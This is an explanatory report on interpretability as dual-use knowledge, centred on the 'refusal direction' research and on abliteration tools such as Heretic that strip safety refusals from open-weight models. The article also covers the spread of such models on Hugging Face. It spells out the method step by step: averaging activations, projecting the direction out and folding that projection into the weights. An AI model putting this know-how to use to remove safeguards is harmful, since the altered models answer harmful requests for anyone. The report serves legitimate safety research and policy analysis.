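# Dual-use knowledge of AI model internals: removing safeguards and implanting behaviors

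## How a model's internal mechanisms are found and changed

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the computations inside a neural network produce its behavior. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers look for the internal states that accompany a behavior, such as refusing a request or recalling a fact. They then test whether those states cause the behavior, and sometimes alter them. Altering them can repair a faulty model, but it can also remove a model's refusals or implant a behavior that its users don't know about.

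### Activations, layers and directions

A language model consists mostly of weights (also called parameters), a very large collection of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. To process a text, the software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately and often retrieves facts learned in training. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations and, unlike weights, they vary with the text.

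A layer computes something from the list of numbers it receives and adds the result to that list, rather than overwriting it. The running sum is called the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes as a communication channel that all the layers share. In a toy model whose lists have only two numbers, a token might start as (1, 1). If the attention part adds (3, 0) and the feed-forward part adds (1, −1), the residual stream is then (5, 0). Real models use thousands of numbers per token, but the addition works the same way. Because each component's output is simply added, researchers can ask how much each one contributed.

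A direction is a vector in this space of activations along which some concept or behavior varies. To measure how much of a direction is in an activation, researchers multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the results. For the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (5, 0), that gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. If the total is high on texts where the model flatters its user and low on texts where it doesn't, the direction may represent flattery.

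Researchers look for directions rather than single entries in the list, called "neurons", because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. Researchers can find a direction by comparing activations on two sets of texts, or by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that splits activations into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. These directions, called SAE features, are often easier to interpret than neurons.

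The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a working hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues treat it as one. It has worked well in practice, but in some documented cases a model spreads a concept over a curved surface or several interacting subspaces. Even when a direction works, it may not be the only one. For instance, a model may represent refusal in several places at once.

### Correlate, cause, change

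Finding activations that correlate with a behavior is easier than showing that the model uses them to produce it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the activations. A high score shows only that the information is present. The probe may be detecting a correlated property (word frequency instead of part of speech, for example), or later layers may never use the information. A very flexible probe can also succeed by memorizing noise. One check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. If accuracy is 95 percent on the real labels and 90 percent on the random ones, the probe has found almost nothing, but if accuracy on the random labels is 55 percent, the result deserves some attention.

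To show that the direction causes the behavior, researchers have to interfere with the direction. They can remove it from the activations while the model runs. In the toy model, subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 0) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which contains none of the direction. If the behavior goes away after removal, that is evidence that the direction was necessary for it. Researchers can also add the direction, or copy the relevant part of the activations from one run into another. If the behavior then appears where it was absent, that is evidence that the direction is sufficient.

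Both tests can mislead. A model may keep a behavior after the removal because a redundant pathway still produces it. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit, a set of connected components that researchers hold responsible for a behavior, typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in that behavior.

A researcher can locate a mechanism correctly and still be unable to change the behavior reliably, because editing the mechanism may have little effect or may work on one kind of input and fail on another. An intervention can also produce the wanted behavior through an unintended route, so that the person who made it controls the model without understanding it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the practical uses of interpretability, lists each paper's method for locating a mechanism separately from its method for intervening, and puts a dash in place of the latter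 where researchers used the finding only for analysis or monitoring.

These steps require different levels of access. Read access lets someone record activations and weights, which is enough for a probe. Write access lets someone change them. A causal test requires temporary write access to activations, so a researcher with only read access can't get past correlation. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a correlate of refusal, tested it causally, and then made a permanent edit.

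### Four ways to change a model

The most common way to change what a model does is prompting, in which a developer or user writes instructions or examples into the text the model receives. Prompting doesn't change the model itself and requires only the ability to send it text. It often works better than methods that intervene on the model's internals, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge in their survey of those methods. However, its effect can fade over a long conversation, and anyone who controls the full input can delete the instructions.

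Fine-tuning is further training on examples. An optimization procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the model's answers resemble the examples. The person running it needs data, computing power and write access to the weights, but does not need to know which weights matter or why. Some developers sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, which gives customers limited, supervised write access. Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, even when the training datasets are harmless and widely used.

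Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Barez and colleagues give the example of an imaginary medical assistant that tells a patient who has fainted to go to the hospital, then backs down when the patient objects. To correct this, an engineer collects pairs of statements, one in which the speaker maintains an assessment and one in which the speaker abandons it, records the activations for each, and takes the average difference. Adding that vector at every step of the answer makes the model more likely to stand by its advice. In the toy model, adding twice the direction (0.6, 0.8) turns (5, 0) into (6.2, 1.6) and raises the component along that direction from 3 to 5. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the effect ends when the vector is no longer added. Steering vectors often become less effective on tasks that differ slightly from the ones used to create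 them.

Model editing directly changes selected weights. The editor first identifies which weights carry an association, such as one between a name and a fact, and then computes a small adjustment that changes the model's output for that input while affecting its other outputs as little as possible. Early methods noticeably harmed the model's general abilities, but later ones cause much less harm.

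| Method | What changes | Access needed | Knowledge of internals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Ability to send text | None |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, through training | Write access to weights, or a developer's fine-tuning service | None |
| Steering | Activations, during a run | Write access to activations | A vector for the behavior and a place to add it |
| Model editing | Chosen weights, by calculation | Write access to weights | Which weights carry the behavior and how to alter them |

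Steering and editing overlap more than the table shows. The residual stream is a sum, so removing a direction from the total gives the same result as removing it from every contribution. The toy contributions (1, 1), (3, 0) and (1, −1) contain 1.4, 1.8 and −0.2 of the direction, which add up to the 3 found earlier. An editor can therefore alter the weights so that no component adds any of the direction to the stream. Arditi and colleagues show that this edit is mathematically equivalent to removing the direction at every point during the run, so a short calculation can make a successful temporary removal permanent.

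### Refusals in the weights and filters around the model

Developers use two kinds of safeguard against harmful requests. The first is trained refusal. After the main training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples or feedback until it declines certain requests, which makes the tendency to decline part of the model's weights. The second is a filter, a separate program that leaves the model itself unchanged. It checks the user's request before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user does, and blocks what it recognizes as harmful. Filters range from simple pattern matching to language models that act as classifiers.

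Barez and colleagues cite work arguing that trained refusals often act as a wrapper around abilities that remain intact. If that is right, someone who removes the refusal can use the ability without teaching the model anything.

When a model is closed, for example because a company offers it only through a website or programming interface, both the trained refusals and the filters sit on the company's computers. A user can try to get around them with clever wording but can't edit the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. The download contains the trained refusals, which the user can edit, but not the filters on the developer's servers. A developer may publish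 a filter alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls disabling it trivial, since the user can run the model without it. Of the two safeguards, skill with model internals therefore helps remove only the trained refusals, because users of open-weight models can avoid the filters without it and users of closed models can't reach the filters to edit them.

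A developer also cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month and which no one could withdraw.

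Not everyone with access to a model's weights can change them in practice. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

### Dual use, marginal risk and the question

Knowledge is dual-use when the same finding or method can serve both protective and harmful ends. Barez and colleagues call interpretability dual-use. In their account, an editing method that corrects errors can also insert them, and a published description of how a monitor works helps attackers avoid it. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organized at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the same point about attacks through prompts. Knowing which internal circuit to disrupt helps an attacker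 target a model more precisely, and a defender can use the same knowledge. Neither document concludes that researchers should stop. Barez and colleagues explicitly oppose restricting the field, arguing that openness lets outsiders check claims and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

A great deal of useful knowledge is dual-use, so what matters is how much harm a piece of knowledge adds, which is called its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies the term to the decision to release a model, where it means how much publishing the weights raises or lowers a risk relative to existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. For a technique, marginal risk is the harm it makes possible beyond what other available methods already allow. Suppose an edit makes a model answer 96 of 100 harmful requests. If cheap fine-tuning gets it to answer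 95, the edit adds little, but if the best alternative gets it to answer only 20, the edit is cause for alarm. Even then, the harm depends on whether the answers are any good, which the count doesn't measure.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a procedure for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI, summarizes the steps. An analyst specifies the threat, describes the risk and defenses that would exist without open models, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to existing research, they found too little evidence to characterize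 the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also attributed part of the disagreement about misuse to studies covering different steps of the procedure under different assumptions.

One weakness of measuring marginal risk is that the baseline moves. A series of techniques, each slightly riskier than the one before, can add up to a large increase in risk even though no single technique shows a large marginal risk. Marginal risk is still the right measure for this question, provided the baseline is stated.

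The danger of editing models may depend on the editor's skill, on write access to the weights, or on the target model's abilities. If it depends on skill, a person who can find and edit mechanisms should be able to get harmful results that an unskilled person with the same weights cannot. If it depends on write access, anyone who can download and fine-tune a model can do the damage, and interpretability saves them some time or money at most. Or the target model's abilities may set the limit, since a model that knows nothing useful about pathogens gives no useful help with them, whether it refuses or not. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material,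 because they had no suppressed ability for an attacker to release. All three explanations can be partly true, and the useful evidence comes from cases that vary one factor and hold the others fixed.

Several research groups are already working to hand interpretability over to AI agents that choose and run the experiments themselves. Barez and colleagues describe agents whose tools include probes, circuit discovery and model editing. An agent with only read access can report correlates but can't test them, while one that can test causes directly already has some of the access needed to alter a model. Calling such an agent domain-restricted because it works only on model internals is reassuring only if that work is low-risk.

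## The refusal direction: one vector that governs refusals

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues tested whether refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in the models' activations. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3). In each model they found a vector that affected refusals. Removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

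### From two averages to one direction

The method starts with two lists of requests, one harmful and one harmless. The researchers run the model on both lists and record its activations after it reads each request and before it begins to answer. They average the activations for each list, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Requests differ in topic, length and wording, but if the lists are varied enough, most of those differences cancel out in the averages, leaving whatever consistently separates the two lists.

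Suppose activations have only three numbers, the harmful average is (4, 1, 0) and the harmless average is (0, 1, 3). The difference is (4, 0, −3), where the middle entry is 0 because the two averages have the same middle entry. Its length is the square root of 16 + 0 + 9, which is 5. Dividing the difference by 5 gives the unit direction (0.8, 0, −0.6), which has length 1.

Each of a model's many layers yields its own difference vector, and most of these vectors are of little use. Arditi and colleagues tested them and picked one per model. Removing the chosen vector had to suppress refusals on a separate set of harmful requests while leaving the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged, and adding it had to cause refusals on harmless requests. These tests measure only the vector's effects, so the choice doesn't depend on what the vector means.

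### Removing the direction

The activation (5, 2, 0) has a component of 5 × 0.8 = 4 along the direction (0.8, 0, −0.6). Subtracting 4 × (0.8, 0, −0.6) leaves (1.8, 2, 2.4), which has no component along that direction. This operation, known as projection, changes only the component along the chosen direction.

Projection affects refusals because it removes the difference between the two averages. The harmful average (4, 1, 0) has a component of 3.2 along the direction, and the harmless average (0, 1, 3) has a component of −1.8. The averages differ only along this direction, so projection turns both into (1.44, 1, 1.92). Later layers can then no longer use this signal to distinguish a typical harmful request from a typical harmless one. Individual requests still differ in every other respect, so the model can still answer them.

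A cruder approach is to subtract the whole difference, (4, 0, −3), from every activation. That turns the harmful average into the harmless one, but it also turns the harmless average into (−4, 1, 6), which is unlike anything the model normally computes. When Arditi and colleagues tried this, it stopped refusals about as effectively as projection. But in Llama-3 8B it raised the prediction error on the model's own answers to harmless requests from 0.195 to 0.441, while projection raised it only to 0.213.

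### Moving the projection into the weights

Applying the projection once to the weights that write to the residual stream avoids the need for software that intervenes at every step of a run.

Each component writes through a matrix, a grid of weights whose columns are vectors that the component can add to the stream. The component's input determines how much of each column it adds. Suppose the columns are (2, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 3). If an input makes the component add twice the first column and once the second, the total is (5, 5, 5), which contains 5 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.6 = 1 of the direction. Projecting the direction out leaves (4.2, 5, 5.6).

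The columns can be projected instead. The first column has a component of 1 along the direction and the second has a component of −1, so removing these components leaves (1.2, 1, 1.6) and (1.8, 3, 2.4). Twice the first plus the second is (4.2, 5, 5.6), as before. The two methods give the same result for every other input too.

Doing this to every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that supplies each token's starting vector, keeps the direction out of the stream entirely. The edited model has the same size and structure as the original and runs without special software. Producing it requires the requests, but no examples of harmful answers and no further training.

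### Two tests of cause

To test removing the refusal direction, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests. They checked the answers for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and used Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognize harmful content, to judge whether the answers were safe. In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction cut the share of answers with a refusal phrase from 95 percent to 1 percent, and the share judged safe from 97 percent to 15 percent.

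The two scores don't always agree. An edited Llama-3 70B, asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, explained that there is none. An edited Gemma 7B, asked how to make a bomb, described something close to a bath bomb. Both answers were harmless, though neither was a refusal. Conversely, an edited Qwen 72B said it could not help with another request and then helped anyway.

In the addition test, the researchers added the difference vector while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because removing the direction suppresses refusal and adding it produces refusal, Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for it.

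They also checked whether the edit merely stops a model from producing the usual words of refusal. An edited Llama-3 8B could still repeat a sentence declining to give bomb-making instructions when asked. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a related check on hazardous knowledge. Removing the refusal direction barely changed the probability that a model assigned to the correct letter on multiple-choice questions, but it made refusals less likely when the model had to answer similar questions in its own words. The edit therefore seems to change whether a model refuses while leaving its knowledge of the subject mostly intact.

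### Attack success and the system prompt

Arditi and colleagues compared the weight edit with other attacks using HarmBench, a benchmark that includes a classifier for detecting whether an answer complies with a harmful request. They ran 159 of its requests with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before the user's text.

| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
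|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

On Qwen 7B, the edit did about as well as an attack that computes a separate string of text for every request, which succeeded 79.5 percent of the time. On the Llama-2 models, the result depended heavily on the system prompt. The wording of the default prompts is a poor explanation for this difference, although Llama-2's tells the model at length to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content and Qwen's only tells it to be a helpful assistant. When the researchers gave Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, attack success fell only from 79.2 to 75.5 percent for the 7B model and from 84.3 to 78.0 percent for the 14B model. Llama-2 apparently responds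 more strongly to system prompts of any kind. Across 12 different prompts, attack success on the edited Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0 percent with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, compared with 76.7 percent and 5.9 points for Qwen 7B.

The last column matters most for judging danger, because anyone who can edit the weights can also leave out the system prompt. The middle column is more useful for understanding the mechanism. Llama-2 still refuses most harmful requests after the chosen direction is removed if the system prompt tells it to, so it must have another way to produce refusals.

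### Effects on other abilities

The edit mostly preserved the models' general abilities, which matters because a high attack success rate would mean little if the models had become incoherent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, the score of the largest model in each family changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points. Across all 13 models, the average loss on general benchmarks was under 1 percent. Qwen 7B was an exception, losing 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on grade-school mathematics problems.

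All 13 models, however, scored lower after the edit on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The drops ranged from 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. One of its questions is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version offered reasons why a government might hide the truth. Like refusing, correcting a user's false premise involves resisting what the user asked for, and the edit may have weakened both.

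Later work suggests that part of this loss came from the way the researchers found the direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimization procedure instead of subtracting averages. The procedure adjusts a vector until adding it makes the model refuse and removing it makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. Across seven models, the drop in TruthfulQA score was on average 40 percent smaller with the optimized vectors. Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 unedited, 47.8 with the averaged direction removed and 51.4 with the optimized one removed. The averaged direction evidently includes some information that has little to do with refusal.

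### What the direction stands for

Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say their method of extracting the direction is probably not the best one. They warn that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models, and they consider each of their measures of coherence flawed. They also say it is unclear what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, but the vector could equally represent harm or danger, or nothing that a person would recognize as a concept.

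Some of their own evidence suggests that the direction represents harmfulness. They examined four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. In these models, harmful requests produced activations closely aligned with the refusal direction of the corresponding chat model, and harmless requests did not. The representation therefore seems to exist before safety training, which then connects it to refusal.

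Other evidence ties the direction more closely to refusal itself. An adversarial suffix is a string of apparent gibberish that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. Arditi and colleagues studied one such suffix on Qwen 1.8B and found that it reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This was one suffix on one small model, so the result can't settle much.

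In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found that activations at the end of the user's request group mainly by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, after the formatting markers that follow the request, activations group mainly by whether the model will refuse. They extracted one direction from each place. Adding either direction to an ordinary request makes the model refuse, so separating the two required an experiment in which they would have opposite effects.

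They solved this by following a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The correct answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding a direction that represents harmfulness should change the answer to yes, while adding one that represents refusal should leave the "No" in place. The harmfulness direction moved the models toward an affirmative answer such as "Certainly", and the refusal direction did not.

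On this account, a model without its refusal direction may still represent a request as harmful. A result from Arditi and colleagues is consistent with this. They gave an edited Llama-3 8B five requests and asked which ones it should refuse. It picked the same three as the unedited model, although its reasons no longer made sense.

### One direction or several

Wollschläger and colleagues also used their optimization procedure to look for further directions, and found that whole cones of directions control refusal in the models they studied. A cone here is the set of all vectors made by mixing a few basis vectors in any positive proportions. If (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both control refusal, and so does every such mixture of them, like (0.6, 0.8, 0), then a whole region of directions controls refusal rather than a single one.

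Perpendicular directions may still depend on each other, since removing one at an early layer can change how much of the other appears later. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter test, in which intervening on one direction must not affect the other anywhere in the model, and found several refusal directions that pass it. They conclude that more than one mechanism produces refusals. But an optimizer that searches thousands of dimensions for vectors that switch refusal off may find some that the model doesn't ordinarily use for refusing. The results show that refusal can be controlled in several independent ways, but they don't quite show that the model itself refuses in several ways.

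Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, argue that the directions that matter are closely related rather than perpendicular. They place a grid of representative points over the cloud of harmful activations, subtract the harmless average from each point to get a set of directions, and search automatically for the combination whose removal yields the most harmful answers. Removing several directions worked better than removing one on all eight models they tested. Attack success rose from 81.1 to 88.1 percent for Qwen 7B, from 38.9 to 96.3 percent for Gemma 2 9B, and from 15.1 to 88.1 percent for Llama-3 8B.

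Those last two gaps are large enough to put the single-direction account in doubt, but the comparison somewhat favors the new method. Its search tried many combinations and kept those that a judge model scored highest, and the headline figures use the best number of directions for each model. The setup also seems to have differed from the original one. Piras and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22.6 percent attack success that Arditi and colleagues reported for Llama-2 7B with its system prompt, but got 0.0 percent. They also measured 43.4 percent on the *unedited* Qwen 7B, compared with 7.0 percent in the earlier paper. Figures from the two papers therefore shouldn't be compared directly, although the comparison within each paper still holds.

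### Distinct directions, one control

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. A user may ask for something the model can't do, leave out necessary information or treat the model as a person with a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, using three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

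The directions were clearly different. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. A score of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

Adding any of these directions nevertheless had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. As Joad and colleagues increased the strength, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, along much the same curve whichever direction they used. They compare this effect to a single control knob. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced. One made the model stress that it isn't human, another made it reply that it didn't understand, and others led to moral objections or legal disclaimers. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that the categories share a core of common features, and that a long tail of more specialized features accounts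 for the differences in style.

Removing directions gave less uniform results. On a test pool that mixed the categories, removing the direction for one category usually reversed only a small share of refusals. In Gemma 2 9B, most of the 11 single-category removals reversed less than 5 percent. But when Joad and colleagues removed one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories, they reversed 81.1 percent of refusals in Gemma, 69.5 percent in Llama-3 8B and 87.1 percent in Qwen 7B.

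The geometry suggests one reason why adding and removing a direction have such different effects. If two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 10 units of the first also adds 5 units along the second, so adding enough of either will increase both. Removing the first direction from the second vector still leaves 87 percent of the second's length. Steering can therefore compensate for a poorly aimed vector by adding more of it, but removal can't be strengthened this way because nothing is left along a direction once it has been fully removed.

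The Joad paper also reports that removing a safety-derived direction made safety refusals collapse but left 30 to 50 percent of other refusals in place. This is hard to reconcile with the very low figures for single categories on the mixed pool, but differences between the test sets may explain the discrepancy. The finding about the mixed direction doesn't depend on this point. Although the paper's title may suggest otherwise, the vector that reversed 70 to 87 percent of refusals was a single direction, computed by subtracting averages as in 2024 but from a broader sample of requests.

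The 2024 result thus holds up better as a claim about how to control refusals than about how models represent them. In many chat models of that period, one well-chosen vector is enough to suppress most refusals. The same models appear to represent refusal with a larger set of overlapping features, which the vector roughly summarizes. The claim about control has exceptions, though. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the best single direction coherently reversed only 4 percent of refusals in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

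### How much understanding the edit requires

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the April 2024 post that first announced the findings, explains that the project began as a search for the refusal circuit. The researchers found a rough outline of one but learned little from it. They then tried the much simpler idea of treating refusal as a direction. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, later called this approach a fallback. The post also says that the team did not know how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how the direction then leads to the words of a refusal.

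The people who invented the edit did not understand the mechanism they were disabling, at least not in the sense that interpretability researchers usually aim for. They needed to know that a model's components add their outputs to a shared stream, that behaviors often correspond to directions in that stream, and that the projection can be built into the weights. Someone who repeats their work needs to know even less, because they can choose the vector by trying candidates and keeping the best. Researchers still dispute whether refusal is one direction or a cone, but the answer does not affect whether the edit works on a given model, which anyone with the weights can test.

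Deeper knowledge seems to improve the result. Wollschläger and colleagues did less damage to truthfulness, and Piras and colleagues succeeded on models where a single direction mostly failed. But both groups got these results largely through automated search against a score. They used their ideas about the geometry of refusal to decide what sort of object to search for, and relied on computing power for much of the search itself. Piras and colleagues' procedure needs a judge model and many trial runs, and they identify the amount of computation the search requires as its main limitation. An attacker who lacks insight into a model's internals can make up for a good deal of it with computation, but still needs write access to the weights.

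## From research finding to public tools

Arditi and colleagues released their experiment code with their 2024 paper, and other developers soon built their own software around the method. *What is abliteration*, a documentation page from the company Abliteration.ai, credits the technique to a developer known as FailSpy, who published it in 2024 and first applied it to Llama-3. The research paper already describes the edit to the weights, so FailSpy's main contribution was probably a version that hobbyists could use. By 2026 someone who wanted a model without refusals could make one with a single command, download one of the thousands that other people had made, or pay a company to run one.

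### A single command

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some expertise. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the company 10a Labs of the people who make and share altered models, reports that a developer had to load a model's weights, find a refusal direction and write a Python program to remove it, or else fine-tune the model on examples that contained no refusals. Then the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, which automates the whole process.

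10a Labs looked for altered models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and separated the originals from repackaged copies. Developers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic came out and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. None of the originals from October 2025 were made with Heretic, but 132 of those from November were, or 55.5 percent of that month's total. The number of accounts that had published an original grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

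Heretic probably doesn't account for the whole increase. If 54 percent of the new models came from it, the share 10a Labs gives for early 2026, people using other methods were still publishing about 155 a month, well above the earlier average. Some of those 155 may be unlabeled Heretic models, since 21 percent of all originals carried no sign of the method used. The earlier average, which covers 22 months, also hides any growth already under way. But Heretic's users do seem to have found the work easier to repeat, since they published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on data without refusals.

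In May 2026 Financial Times journalists used the program to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the newspaper's report as reprinted in The Irish Times. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that removing safeguards used to take a more informed and persistent person but had become much easier for the average person.

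The test is good evidence that removing the safeguards takes little time and skill, but weaker evidence of danger, because the journalists did not report comparing the answers with what a search engine would have given them. Weidmann also told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

### Why the counts differ

Estimates of the number of altered models range from 3,500 to more than 12,000. Weidmann gave the Financial Times figures for Heretic. NPR, the American public radio network, reported how many abliterated models Hugging Face listed, in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Orr's *One Pass to Break Them All* (2026), written for Alice, a company that sells AI security services, gives another count. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), an academic study from Drexel University,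 describes its method in the most detail and reports the largest number of downloads.

| Who counted | Date | What they counted | Number | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching a broad list of keywords | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| Orr, for Alice | March 2026 | Models tagged "abliterated" | Over 4,800 | Over 3.5 million |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories that a language model judged relevant | 12,360 | Not given |
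| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with Heretic | Over 3,500 | 13 million |
| NPR, in WXXI News | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 (about 600 in 2024) | Not given |

Sokhansanj's count, the earliest, is larger than some later ones mainly because it covers more kinds of model. Orr and NPR counted only models labeled as abliterated. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for 18 terms, among them "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay", so his total includes models altered by fine-tuning or merging. It may also include models that never lost their refusals, since a keyword doesn't prove an alteration. When 10a Labs ran a similar search and had a language model sort the results, the model discarded 30.3 percent of them as irrelevant. No one at the company checked that sorting against human judgment, so its total is uncertain too.

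A keyword search can also miss models whose names and descriptions don't contain the keywords. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of how criminals use these models, calls finding them on a large scale the biggest barrier to research. According to 10a Labs, the researchers started with a small set of known examples, trained a system to recognize related models, and identified 11,000. They published the study in August 2025, about a month before Sokhansanj finished collecting his 8,608.

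Hugging Face stores files in repositories, and several repositories can hold versions of the same model. After one developer publishes an altered model, others often compress it so that it will run on an ordinary computer, and upload the result under their own names. The 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found consist of 3,471 originals (28 percent), 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets.

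Copies may also explain Weidmann's figure of 3,500. The rates that 10a Labs reports imply that Heretic users had published roughly 820 originals by early March 2026. Counting the originals and an average of 2.4 copies of each, that makes about 2,800 repositories, and two more months at the same pace would bring the total to around 4,000. His figure is therefore plausible only if he counted copies.

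The download figures are harder to interpret because Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people download a model, and it counts another download when the same person sets up a new computer. Sokhansanj also had no figures for 837 of his repositories. For comparison, the unaltered model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as all the models in his dataset combined.

Orr's 3.5 million is hard to reconcile with Weidmann's 13 million two months later. Weidmann calls his models "decensored", so many of them may lack the tag that Orr searched for. The two men may also have used different totals, because Hugging Face gives one for the past month and one since publication, but Orr calls his figure cumulative. Neither man is a disinterested source, since Alice sells protection against misuse and Weidmann is promoting his own program.

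### Copies that outlast the original

The copies make altered models hard to withdraw. If Hugging Face removes an original, compressed copies of it remain available from other accounts and from sites such as Ollama, which lets people download and run models with very little setup. 10a Labs found that other people had made about 1,800 copies from one developer's 192 originals.

Three accounts produced 52 percent of the compressed copies, and the largest takes requests from users. 10a Labs therefore argues that acting against a few copiers would affect availability more than acting against the many people who make the models being copied. Hugging Face has since removed the profile and models of one of the three accounts, which had published 936 copies, but 10a Labs says other copies of those models still circulate. Removing the large accounts would probably slow the spread of new models more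 than it would reduce the supply of old ones, because anyone who has already downloaded a model can upload it again.

Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his program available to the public if platforms begin to remove abliterated models.

### Altered models as a paid service

Running an altered model at home requires a powerful enough computer, which has limited most of this activity to small models. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters. A hosting company removes this limit by running the model on its own machines and charging for access. Such services were rare at first. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

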